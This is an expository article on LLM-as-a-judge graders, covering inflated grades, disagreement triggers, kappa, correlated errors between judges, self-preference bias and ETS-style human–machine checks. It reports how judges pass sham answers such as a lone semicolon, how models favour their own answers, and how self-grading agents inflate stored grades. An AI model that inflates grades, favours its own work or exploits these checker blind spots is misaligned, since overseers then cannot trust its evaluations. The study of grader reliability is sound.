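# Using disagreement between judges to recalibrate or override automated graders

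## Automated graders, inflated grades and disagreement triggers

An automated grader is a program that scores work in place of a human examiner. Older graders follow fixed rules, such as comparing an answer with a key or running a program against a set of tests. Since 2023, many graders have been large language models, an approach researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". The model receives a task, an answer and usually a rubric, which lists the criteria and the points for each. It returns a score, or only a pass or fail, often with a few sentences of reasons. Automated graders are attractive because they reduce the amount of human work. For *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed about 200 hours of human work to label the feedback that five models had written on 366 faulty student programs.

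The grading prompt in *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is fairly typical. It contains a mathematics problem, a student's whole answer, and a reference solution with running point totals beside its lines, where "3 points" means the student has got everything right up to that line. The grader must compare the two solutions, find the steps the student carried out correctly, and return a score with a short explanation.

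A pass/fail grader can pass bad work, which is a false pass, or fail good work, which is a false fail. The false-pass rate is the share of *bad* work that passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of *good* work that fails. When a grader gives points, the counterpart of a false pass is an inflated grade, one higher than the work deserves under the stated criteria. The reference for what the work deserves is usually an expert's judgment, which can also be wrong.

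### Two cases of inflation

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on the 2025 state exam for lawyers who want to join Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, each drafted a judgment on an unseen case within the time limit for human candidates. The official committee marked the drafts out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o then graded the same drafts using the correct legal analysis and eight scoring criteria taken from the committee's documents.

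| Draft by | Committee, total | GPT-4o, total | Difference | Committee, legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | +51 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | +60 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | +77 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three drafts, while GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. The size of the error is arguably less troubling than how little GPT-4o's marks separated the drafts. Its marks differed by only five points between the best draft and the worst, compared with 29 for the committee, and it ranked Claude's draft first. The marks for style and language were close for the better drafts (7 against 8 out of 10), so almost all the inflation was in the marks for legal substance, where the committee found citations of articles that do not exist and real provisions applied to the wrong points. Its members admitted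 that the drafts had looked professional to them too until they read closely. Three drafts and one grader, by now an old model, make a tiny sample, but ordinary differences between examiners would hardly explain a 51-point gap.

RealMath-Eval is larger and uses newer graders. Mao and colleagues collected 224 handwritten answers from Chinese-style high-school exams, 16 for each of 14 problems, and had experts score them step by step.

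Mao and colleagues describe these only as high-school exams whose text they translated into English, so "Chinese-style" is an inference. Four models then graded every answer. The best, Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the expert's score exactly on 37.9 percent of answers and missed by two points or more on 26.3 percent. The worst, DeepSeek-V3.2, matched on 25.9 percent and missed by two points or more on 48.7 percent. A vague rubric does not explain these errors, because a second human who graded 50 of the answers blind matched the expert's score on 82 percent and never differed from it by two points or more.

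Those counts don't distinguish grades that were too high from grades that were too low. The evidence for leniency comes from the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's grade was off by at least two points, which Mao and colleagues sorted by cause. In 26, the model and the experts differed on how heavily to penalise an error, and the model often gave credit that the rubric did not allow. Another 20 involved logical gaps that the experts penalised more severely, and the other 18 involved skipped or unorthodox steps.

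One of these answers shows the fault especially clearly. The problem asked students to simplify a trigonometric function, find its period and increasing intervals, and prove an inequality. Early on, the student wrote 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, then used the wrong function for the rest of the answer. The expert gave 2 points out of 14. Gemini found the mistake but deducted too little for it, giving 11 points. It called the slip a "Major Error", but awarded marks for the later steps because they followed logically from it. It also noted that the wrong function reached the required minimum by coincidence. The prompt did ask for partial credit, which may partly explain the high score.

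The same graders did better on answers written by other language models. The share of Gemini's grades that were off by two points or more fell from 28.7 to 12.8 percent. A grader that seems accurate when tested on machine-written answers may therefore do much worse on people's work.

### Which way graders err

Language-model graders often inflate grades, but not all automated graders do. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers that compare a final mathematical answer with a key. When these programs passed an answer, it was correct more than 99 percent of the time. But they rejected about 14 percent of correct answers on average, because rules often fail to recognize equivalent forms such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". In examples from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a strict rule checker rejected a correct formula because of its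 formatting, while the model o3 gave credit for sets of solutions that were only partly right.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the graders that supply rewards during model training. The error rates below come from that survey.

| Grader | Material | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500, a mathematics test | 0% | 10.4% |
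| Language-model grader | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Weak language model with a rubric | Medical answers | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak language model with a rubric | Science answers | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | Answers with artificially corrupted negatives | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The last row is an exception to the pattern, and so are software tests. A test suite is as mechanical as an answer key, but it often passes faulty programs because it checks only the cases somebody thought to include. Tests written by language models can also reject correct repairs. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's error depends more on what the grader checks and who built it than on the family it belongs to. In a Cambridge-led study reported by 张 (2026) in *AI与人*, models also erred in both directions on essays, marking weak ones up and strong ones down.

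Even with fixed error rates, a grader can overstate one batch of work and understate another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes a grader that passes 30 percent of incorrect answers and fails 10 percent of correct ones. If a share θ of the answers is correct, the expected pass rate is

$$0.9\,\theta + 0.3\,(1-\theta).$$

This equals θ only when θ is 75 percent. The grader overstates accuracy below that point and understates it above. For example, its figure is 60 percent when half the answers are correct and 87 percent when 95 percent are correct.

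### From a grade to a correction

A second judgment can expose an inflated grade even when no one knows in advance which grades are wrong. The procedure is a loop of six steps, which the trigonometry answer can illustrate. Mao and colleagues did not run such a system, but their data include most of what it would need.

1. The grader scores the work. Gemini gave the answer 11 out of 14.
2. A checker judges the same work independently. Here it is the expert, who gave 2. It could also be a test, a retrieved fact or another model.
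3. A measure turns the two judgments into a gap. The signed gap is the grader's score minus the checker's, here 11 − 2 = +9. A positive value suggests inflation.
4. A trigger compares the gap with a threshold. With a threshold of +2, it fires.
5. The alarm starts an action. The operator might replace the 11 with the 2, or send the answer to a second expert.
6. Someone tests whether the action was right, using evidence beyond the two judgments already in conflict. A second expert could mark the answer blind.

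The sixth step is easy to leave out. When Mao and colleagues reviewed the disagreements, they also looked for and corrected transcription mistakes and unreasonable marks from the original teachers. A rule that always moved the grade to the teacher's mark would have copied such errors into the results.

The second step accounts for most of the cost. If an expert marks every answer, the automated grader is unnecessary. So operators either have an expensive checker mark a sample or have a cheap one mark everything. A cheap checker, often another language model, may make the same mistakes as the grader.

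The trigger can make two kinds of error, which are easy to confuse with the grader's. It can raise a false alarm by flagging a sound grade, or miss an error by letting a wrong grade through. If the checker had been a second lenient model that gave the trigonometry answer 10, the gap would have been +1 and the trigger would not have fired. The grader would have inflated the grade, and the trigger would have missed the error. If a careless checker gives 5 to an answer that deserves the 11 it received, the trigger raises a false alarm even though the grader made no error.

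RealMath-Eval's comparison of two human experts may help in choosing a disagreement threshold. The experts differed on nine of the 50 answers (18 percent), always by less than two points. A trigger that fired at any difference would have flagged all nine, even though both experts were competent and used the same rubric, while a trigger set at two points would have flagged none.

The right response to a disagreement trigger depends on whether the fault lies in one grade or in the grader. An override replaces a single grade. Recalibration changes how the grader produces all its scores, or how people interpret them, through a new prompt, a different model or a statistical correction. Unlike an override, it can correct grades for work that no checker has seen, but it can also make accurate grades wrong.

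The Polish scores show why correcting a grader's average error is not enough. GPT-4o's totals exceed the committee's by 62.7 points on average. Subtracting that from each total gives about 25, 27 and 22, where the committee gave 37, 30 and 8. The average is now right and all three drafts fail, as they should. But subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking or the gaps between drafts, so Claude's draft still comes first and Bielik's is still close behind the others.

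Changing the grader's instructions doesn't reliably fix the problem either. When Mao and colleagues told Gemini to verify each step before scoring, the share of answers it misgraded by two points or more rose from 28.7 to 34.8 percent. Adding two example answers to the same problem, with their grades, only brought the share down to 26.0 percent.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

People usually want to know how closely the grader and reference agree overall before they set a trigger. Most validation studies first report raw agreement, the share of items on which the two give the same verdict, but this figure can make a poor grader look good.

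Jain and colleagues had 14 language models judge whether pieces of programming feedback were valid. Most of the models recognised more than 96 percent of the valid pieces but typically caught fewer than 25 percent of the invalid ones. About 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid. The table applies these figures to 1,000 invented items, treating 96 and 25 percent as exact rates.

| | Reference: good | Reference: bad | Total |
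|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 888 | 56 | 944 |
| Grader: fail | 37 | 19 | 56 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The two agree on 888 + 19 = 907 items, or 90.7 percent, yet the grader passed 56 of the 75 bad items. A grader that passed every item would agree more often, on 92.5 percent of items.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement goes beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

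Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the grader and reference kept their overall pass rates but their verdicts were independent. In the table, $p_e$ is 0.944 × 0.925 + 0.056 × 0.075, or about 0.877. Kappa is then (0.907 − 0.877) / (1 − 0.877), about 0.24 before rounding the inputs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0, which the grader that passes everything would get, means agreement no better than chance.

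Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance, for 21 language-model graders. On MT-Bench, where graders choose the better of two responses, raw agreement was about 85 percent and kappa was about 0.48. Chance correction probably does not explain the whole gap, because chance agreement would have to be near 0.7, which is implausibly high for a benchmark with balanced labels. The warning about headline agreement still applies, but the two figures may not cover the same items, since the raw figure excludes comparisons that the human experts called a tie.

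Kappa can also be low when agreement is high. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for a rating scale on which two sets of scores matched exactly 78.6 percent of the time and never differed by more than one point. Nearly all the ratings fell into one category, so the agreement expected by chance was about as high as the observed agreement, and a few items could change kappa substantially.

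Kappa also doesn't show whether the grader is too lenient or too harsh. Swapping the 56 false passes in the table with the 37 false fails leaves kappa at 0.24, even though the grader goes from lenient to harsh. The average signed gap does show the direction, but false fails offset false passes. The grader passes 94.4 percent of the items and the reference passes 92.5 percent, a difference of under two points. The problem is visible in the false-pass rate, since the grader passes 56 of the 75 items that the reference fails.

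## What makes a second opinion independent

A checker exposes an inflated grade only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the grader. Each score is the grade the work deserves plus the scorer's error, so the signed gap (the grader's score minus the checker's) equals the grader's error minus the checker's error. A second lenient model would have missed the inflated trigonometry grade because its error would have cancelled most of Gemini's.

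With pass/fail grades the effect is easy to count. Suppose the grader and the checker each pass 20 percent of bad answers. If their errors are independent, both pass 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of the bad answers. More generally, if each passes a share p of bad answers and their errors have a correlation φ, the share that both pass is

$$p^2 + \varphi\,p(1-p).$$

The phi coefficient, φ, is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is 0 when the two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they err on exactly the same items. At φ = 0.39, both judges pass 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16, or about 10 percent, of the bad answers. The table applies this to 1,000 bad answers.

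| | Independent errors | φ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass it | 40 | 102 |
| Only the grader passes it | 160 | 98 |
| Only the checker passes it | 160 | 98 |
| Both fail it | 640 | 702 |

The grader makes 200 false passes in either case. An independent checker contradicts 160 of them, but the correlated one contradicts only 98. The other 102 produce no disagreement, so no disagreement threshold can flag them. Yet the two judges agree on 80 percent of bad answers when their errors are correlated, up from 68 percent when they are independent. A team that chooses its checker because it agrees well with the grader may therefore pick the less useful one.

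Correlation matters even more, in relative terms, when the judges are accurate. If each judge passes only 5 percent of bad answers, a correlation of φ = 0.39 raises the share that both pass to 2.1 percent, more than eight times the 0.25 percent expected if they were independent.

### Nine judges, about two votes

The value of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether the second of two statements follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the reference. The models disagreed with that label on 28 to 36 percent of items.

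Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong, computed φ for all 36 pairs of models, and put the average into a formula from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

Averaging the errors of k judges divides the variance by k if the errors are independent. If they are correlated, the variance shrinks only as much as it would with $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of effective votes. The average correlation between the judges' errors (φ) was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Adding more judges would hardly help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ never exceeds about 2.6 at that correlation.

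All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The models gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items, and 9.1 percent of those verdicts were wrong, compared with roughly 0.02 percent for independent judges. These counts imply that the models chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 items and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. A disagreement trigger could have flagged those 22 items but not the 29 on which the models agreed.

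The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8 percent. In a simulation where the same models erred independently, accuracy reached about 94 percent. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but picking that model in advance requires an answer key.

Item difficulty, as measured by how much people disagreed, explains little of the correlation between the models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average φ fell to 0.06. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced the effective votes to 1.94. Using different vendors did not guarantee different errors either, since the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini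 highest at 0.60. Pairs from the same family averaged only about 0.05 more than the rest, though there were just two such pairs.

The reference labels are the weakest part of the study. A third of the items came from the group on which people disagreed most, and at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. A model marked wrong on a contested item may have given the answer that a large minority of annotators chose, so the 51 shared failures probably include some that are not clear mistakes. The main result still holds on the 179 clearer items, where the models had only 2.67 effective votes.

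### From classification to open-ended grading

Kohli's tasks have a short list of permitted answers, whereas a grader with a rubric must decide how much credit an essay or a proof deserves. The formula applies to any task where someone can mark each judge's verdict right or wrong, but the value 0.39 may not carry over. Kohli found 1.99 effective votes when the same models chose the better of two responses, a task closer to ordinary grading but still limited to two options.

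*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured the correlation among false passes alone, which is the figure required for the opening arithmetic. The study took true factual claims, changed a number or a name in each, and asked three small language models whether the altered claims were true. The average correlation between the models' false passes was 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names. All three models accepted the same false claim 3.1 times as often as expected by chance for changed numbers, and 18.1 times as often for changed names.

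For essays, chatbot replies and dialogue, the best evidence comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which compares three language-model graders with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted rating. From each of seven sets of human ratings, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 ratings on which Jev was most confidently wrong. The language models gave the same wrong rating as Jev in 96.0 percent of their verdicts, compared with about 50 percent expected if their errors were independent. The vendors' more expensive models did so in 94.8 percent.

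So a differently built judge can still make the same errors, even in open-ended grading. But on six of the seven sets, Jev and the language models gave lower ratings on average than people did, so the shared errors were mostly not errors of leniency. Many of Jev's confident errors also fell on work that the human raters disagreed about. The study is good evidence that judges share errors, but much weaker evidence that they share a tendency to inflate ratings.

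### Modelling the correlation

If judges share a bias, it may be possible to estimate and remove it. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of the work's quality and hidden confounders, such as a taste for long answers. The method, which needs no answer key, first measures how each pair of judges' scores move together after accounting for the other judges' scores. It then separates direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many of them. The simpler version treats the strongest factor as quality and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that factor.

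Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small models. On the six datasets with numerical scores, its error was 5 to 33 percent lower than that of a simple average. The headline reduction of 26.8 percent is against majority voting on one dataset, where a simple average achieved most of the same gain. On five of the six classification or preference datasets, a version of CARE was the most accurate method. The best version varied between datasets, so someone without labels would struggle to know which to trust. On one dataset, the simpler version scored 54.3 percent, compared with 62.6 percent for majority voting.

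One test measured false passes by giving the panel sham answers, such as a lone semicolon or the words "Thought process:", along with the correct answer for comparison. Majority voting passed between 44 and 67 percent of the shams, depending on the type. CARE passed no shams of two types, but it passed 37 to 50 percent of the other four types.

Kohli is pessimistic about such methods. Two established ways of combining votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have if the judges' errors were independent. Kohli argues that CARE would meet the same limit but did not test it. These results are compatible with CARE's gains, which are measured against majority voting, a much lower baseline than the accuracy of independent judges. Better weights can reduce the influence of a shared preference for longer answers, but they can't add information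 that every judge lacks.

CARE also depends on quality being the strongest influence the judges' scores share. If fluent writing raises all their scores more than correct reasoning does, the method could treat fluency as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a few human-rated items to identify which shared influence is quality, but this requires outside evidence. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) avoids assuming independence by considering every pattern of errors logically consistent with the verdicts.

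### A two-part criterion for a usable checker

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that store their past answers, grade them, and consult them in later tasks. An inflated grade harms those later tasks because the agent treats a wrong answer as a good example. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered factual questions and graded its own answers. It approved 144 of 300 stored answers, of which 15 were correct.

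Let r be the grader's score, V the checker's score and U the reference. The grader's error is b = r − U, and the checker's is ν = V − U. Asadolahi and colleagues require two things of a checker:

- its scores must track the truth, so Corr(V, U) should be high;
- its errors must not follow the grader's, so Corr(ν, b) should be close to zero.

The second condition follows from what happens when someone uses the checker to correct a grade. Suppose the correction moves each grade a fraction α of the way towards the checker's score. The new error is (1 − α)b + αν. Now write the checker's error as ν = βb + η, where βb repeats the grader's error and η is unrelated to it. The new error becomes

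$$\bigl(1-\alpha(1-\beta)\bigr)\,b+\alpha\eta.$$

If β is 1, the correction leaves the grader's error at full size for any α and only adds noise. If β is 0 and η is small, a large step removes most of the error. Neither condition rules out a constant difference, so a checker that is always two points too harsh could still meet both.

The team tested six checkers on Haiku's grades, using each one to lower suspicious grades and measuring how much the correlation between the grades and the truth rose from 0.22. Correcting with the true answers raised it by 0.75.

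| Checker | Correlation with the grader's errors | Correlation with the truth | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering again | −0.03 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Haiku, as an adversarial judge | 0.36 | 0.22 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | +0.10 |
| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | +0.59 |

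The strongest judge helped a little, but outside evidence helped far more. GPT-5.4's judgments matched the truth more closely than those of the smaller GPT models, but its errors correlated with Haiku's about as strongly as GPT-5.4-mini's did. Averaging the three GPT models gave a gain of only 0.05. When all three agreed, they were right 21 percent of the time.

With retrieval, the correction lowered 123 of the 144 approved grades without changing the grades of any of the 15 correct answers, but 15 is a small sample for judging whether the correction is safe. Checking a factual question against retrieved evidence also comes close to looking up the answer, so retrieval would probably help less with an essay or a research plan, where no document contains the right grade.

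### Shared answers and self-preference

A model grader can inflate a grade because it would have made the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

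Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, with its own answers as the key for marking other models. The judge passed any wrong answer that matched its own, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

Self-preference is a separate problem, in which a model favours its own work more than the quality justifies. It is hard to measure because a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) tried to control for quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by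 at most 0.25.

Each of the 20 models compared its own answer with an equally good one twice, with the order reversed the second time. To measure self-preference, Yang and colleagues took the rate at which a model chose its own answer both times and subtracted the rate at which it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest self-preference, at +0.307. It chose its own answer in 74.1 percent of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229.

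Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other answers, and three showed no clear bias. Seven of the 20 failed a basic test of telling good answers from bad ones, so their figures mean little. Among the 13 that passed, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, including some of the best at spotting quality, so a model's ability is a poor guide to its fairness. For the four most biased models tested, asking for separate choices on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity reduced the bias by 31.5 percent on average.

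The measurement relies on two model judges to decide which answers are equally good. When three human experts grouped deliberately difficult cases by quality, their groupings matched the models' decisions on 79.8 percent of pairs. If LongCat's answers had real merits that both model judges missed, the method would count them as self-preference. It also can't distinguish a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for answers from its model family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined judges that handle images as well as text and found a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models. A checker from the same family as the model that wrote the work is therefore a poor choice, even if it differs from the grader.

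### Checkers ranked by the evidence they add

The table lists kinds of checker from least to most independent. The order is based on studies of different tasks, so the ranking of neighbouring entries is uncertain.

| Checker | What it adds | Errors it can still share with the grader |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, run again | Another random draw | Every stable bias |
| A stronger model | More knowledge and better reasoning | Misconceptions common to language models |
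| A model from another family | Somewhat different training | Misconceptions common to language models |
| A retrieved source or other tool | Facts from outside the model | Misreading the source, or trusting a bad one |
| An executed test | The observed behaviour of the work | A misunderstanding of the task built into the test |
| A person | Different experience, and the ability to investigate | Being impressed by polished work |

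Running the same model again reduces random variation but leaves its bias in place. For essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) concluded that replication "sharpens a biased estimate". A judge that always prefers the first of two responses would give the same verdict on every run, and Norman and colleagues found that agreement between repeated runs could exceed 0.95 in a judge with severe position bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which ran each question 50 times, found little further benefit after about 20 runs.

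The order of the next two rows is the least certain. A stronger model is right more often, but its remaining errors tend to resemble those of other strong models. A model from another family at least avoids the grader's own self-preference. Neither is given any information that the grader lacked.

Retrieved evidence can reduce the errors that judges share, even when the judges stay the same. When Zhou and Lin gave their three models a trusted reference for each claim, they saw no case in which all three accepted the same false claim. These were ideal conditions, because the references were known to be relevant and correct. With references from an ordinary keyword search, the models still accepted fewer false claims than they did without references, but they also accepted fewer true ones.

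Executed tests can help even when the right answer is unavailable. Asadolahi and colleagues built such a test for an agent that writes database queries. The test flagged any query that crashed, gave different results when run twice, returned nothing when an answer was expected, or searched for a name not in the question. About 90 percent of the flagged queries were wrong, compared with about 46 percent of all queries. The test missed many errors, but lowering the grades of the agent's flagged memories raised its accuracy from 54.0 to 56.9 percent, averaged over two runs of 1,534 questions. An agent with no memory scored 52.4 percent.

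People come last in the table because their errors seem to differ most from a model's and from one another's. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice the figure for the nine models. This estimate may be too high, because Kohli drew the labels at random from each item's pool, which hides any group of annotators who tend to make the same mistakes. People can also share the grader's weaknesses. The Polish examiners, for example, at first thought the drafts looked professional. A person who only skims the work may add little, but looking up the citations gives them evidence the grader didn't have.

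## Flagging, escalating and overriding a single grade

Exam boards compared human and machine scores long before language models became graders. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, used human examiners' scores and checked them with a program called e-rater. E-rater measures about ten features of an essay, such as grammar, vocabulary and organisation, and converts them into a score. The same procedure would work with the roles reversed, with a language model as the grader and a person or a test as the checker.

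### A fixed margin between two scores

ETS originally had two trained readers score every GRE essay on a six-point scale. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, describe a cheaper system that needs only one reader for most essays:

1. One person and e-rater each score the essay.
2. If the two scores are close enough, the person's score stands.
3. If they are too far apart, a second person reads the essay, and ETS averages the two human scores.
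4. If the two people differ by more than a point, ETS obtains another human score.

Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, set the margin for a second reading at 0.5 points. Suppose a reader gives an essay 4. If e-rater gives it 3.8, the 4 stands. If e-rater gives it 3.2, the reader's score is 0.8 points higher, so a second person reads the essay. If that person gives it 3, the final score is 3.5, which is the average of the two human scores and doesn't include e-rater's.

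ETS seems to have acted on wide gaps in either direction, which makes sense because a tired reader can be too harsh or too lenient. An operator worried only about inflation could skip reviewing the negative gaps.

Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005) report an early trial of the idea in *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, with 5,950 people who had taken the writing section twice. They used each person's total from one sitting, based on at least four human ratings, as the reference for scores from the other. The check required a second reader about 15 percent of the time.

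| Scoring method for each essay | Within half a point of the reference | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One reader, checked by e-rater | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two readers | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One reader's score combined with e-rater's | 77.7% | 94.2% |

A second reader for every essay added 3.7 percentage points on the half-point measure. The check gained 2.6 of those points with about 15 percent of the extra reading. Some of the remaining disagreement with the reference comes from people writing better on some days than on others, not from scoring error.

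In a later ETS experiment, this design worked well even with a biased checker. Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, deliberately biased e-rater, as if ETS had trained it on weaker candidates. The need for extra human readings rose by 5 to 8 percent, yet the final scores agreed more closely with all-human scoring. The extra false alarms added cost without putting e-rater's bias into anyone's score, and they probably improved agreement by giving more essays a second human reading.

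Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman of ETS argued in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (2017) for replacing the check with a combination of human and machine scores. The last row of the table also supports combining scores. This works well when both scores contain random errors that partly cancel, but it does not adequately correct a badly inflated grade. Averaging Gemini's 11 for the trigonometry answer with the expert's 2 gives 6.5, still more than three times the expert's mark.

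A signed gap needs two scores on the same scale, and it gives the size and direction of the disagreement. It can't reveal an error that both scorers make. A fixed margin doesn't account for the consequences of a gap. If the pass mark is 50, a two-point gap between 51 and 49 changes the result, but a ten-point gap between 80 and 70 doesn't. An operator may want a narrower margin near the pass mark.

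### Five votes on one answer

When judges return only pass or fail, an operator can't measure how far apart their scores are but can count their votes. If five judges examine one piece of feedback on a student's program, and three pass it while two reject it, the outcome depends on the operator's rule for handling split votes.

- **Majority.** Three rejections are enough to fail the feedback. There are only two, so it passes.
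- **Unanimity.** The feedback passes only if all five judges pass it, so it fails. A softer version accepts any unanimous verdict and sends every split vote to a person.
- **Minority veto.** A chosen number of rejections, smaller than a majority, overturns a pass. If the number is two, the feedback fails.

Except for the softer version of unanimity, these rules differ only in how many rejections they require. The table shows how much that number matters, assuming that each judge passes 96 percent of good work and rejects 25 percent of bad work, and that the judges' errors are independent.

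| Rule | Rejections needed | Bad work it rejects | Good work it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 1 of 1 | 25% | 4% |
| Majority | 3 of 5 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Minority veto | 2 of 5 | 37% | 1.5% |
| Unanimity | 1 of 5 | 76% | 18% |

A majority vote rejects fewer bad items than a single judge does, because each judge misses more bad items than it catches and three of the five will rarely catch the same one. The two-vote veto does better than a single judge on both measures, although this depends on the judges' errors being independent.

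### Fourteen lenient judges

Jain and colleagues tested these rules on real votes about programming feedback. Most of their 14 models were roughly as lenient as the hypothetical judges in the table above. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught more of the invalid feedback than any other model (53.5 percent) but recognised the least valid feedback (83.8 percent).

A majority vote caught 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback. A veto by any four of the 14 models raised this to 30.9 percent and still passed 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. That is a small improvement for 14 models, and most of the invalid feedback still got through.

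Shared errors explain why the veto didn't do better. All 14 models missed the same 26 percent of the invalid items, and no veto can catch an item that every judge passes. If each model had caught only 15 percent of the invalid items, but independently, all 14 would have missed only about 10 percent. A one-vote veto could have caught the other 74 percent, but it could also have rejected up to 42 percent of the valid feedback, because only about 58 percent was labelled correctly by all 14 models. The true figure is probably lower than 42 percent, because some models gave no usable label for some items, and a missing label is not a rejection.

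Missing labels were a serious practical problem. About 9.7 percent of the judges' outputs had no usable label, often because a model had miscopied the feedback or broken the required format. The majority rule needed eight votes to pass an item, so a missing vote had the same effect as a rejection. Its largest error in estimating how much of a model's feedback was valid was 14.8 percentage points, which fell to 4.8 after Jain and colleagues repaired most of the missing labels. The veto counted only actual rejections, so missing labels hardly affected it, and its largest error after the repairs was 2.8 points.

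Those last figures measure errors in overall pass rates, and a method can estimate a pass rate well while getting many single items wrong. Suppose a grader passes all 1,000 pieces of feedback in the earlier example, of which 75 are invalid. At the rates Jain and colleagues measured, the four-vote veto would overturn about 65 passes, about 23 for invalid feedback and 42 for valid feedback. The estimated pass rate would be 93.5 percent, close to the true 92.5 percent, because the 52 remaining false passes would largely offset the 42 new false fails. But the share of correct verdicts would fall from 92.5 percent to just under 91 percent.

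The veto is more useful as a reason to review an item again. A person who reviewed the 65 flagged items would find 23 bad ones, or about one in three, compared with about one in 13 if they reviewed items at random.

Jain and colleagues chose four votes because that number worked best on their labelled data, so another task would need its own labels and perhaps a different number. Their regression method, which corrects for each judge's known bias, gave better estimates of the pass rate but doesn't identify which items are wrong.

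### Whether disputed items are usually wrong

A split vote shows that at least one judge is mistaken, but not which one. Some evidence on this comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, who built a benchmark for models that compare an answer with a reference answer. They started with over 1.3 million answers from 53 language models and filtered them in stages:

1. Three models of different sizes from the Qwen2.5 family gave quick verdicts, with help from a rule-based checker on mathematics. The team discarded the items on which all the verdicts agreed, as too easy.
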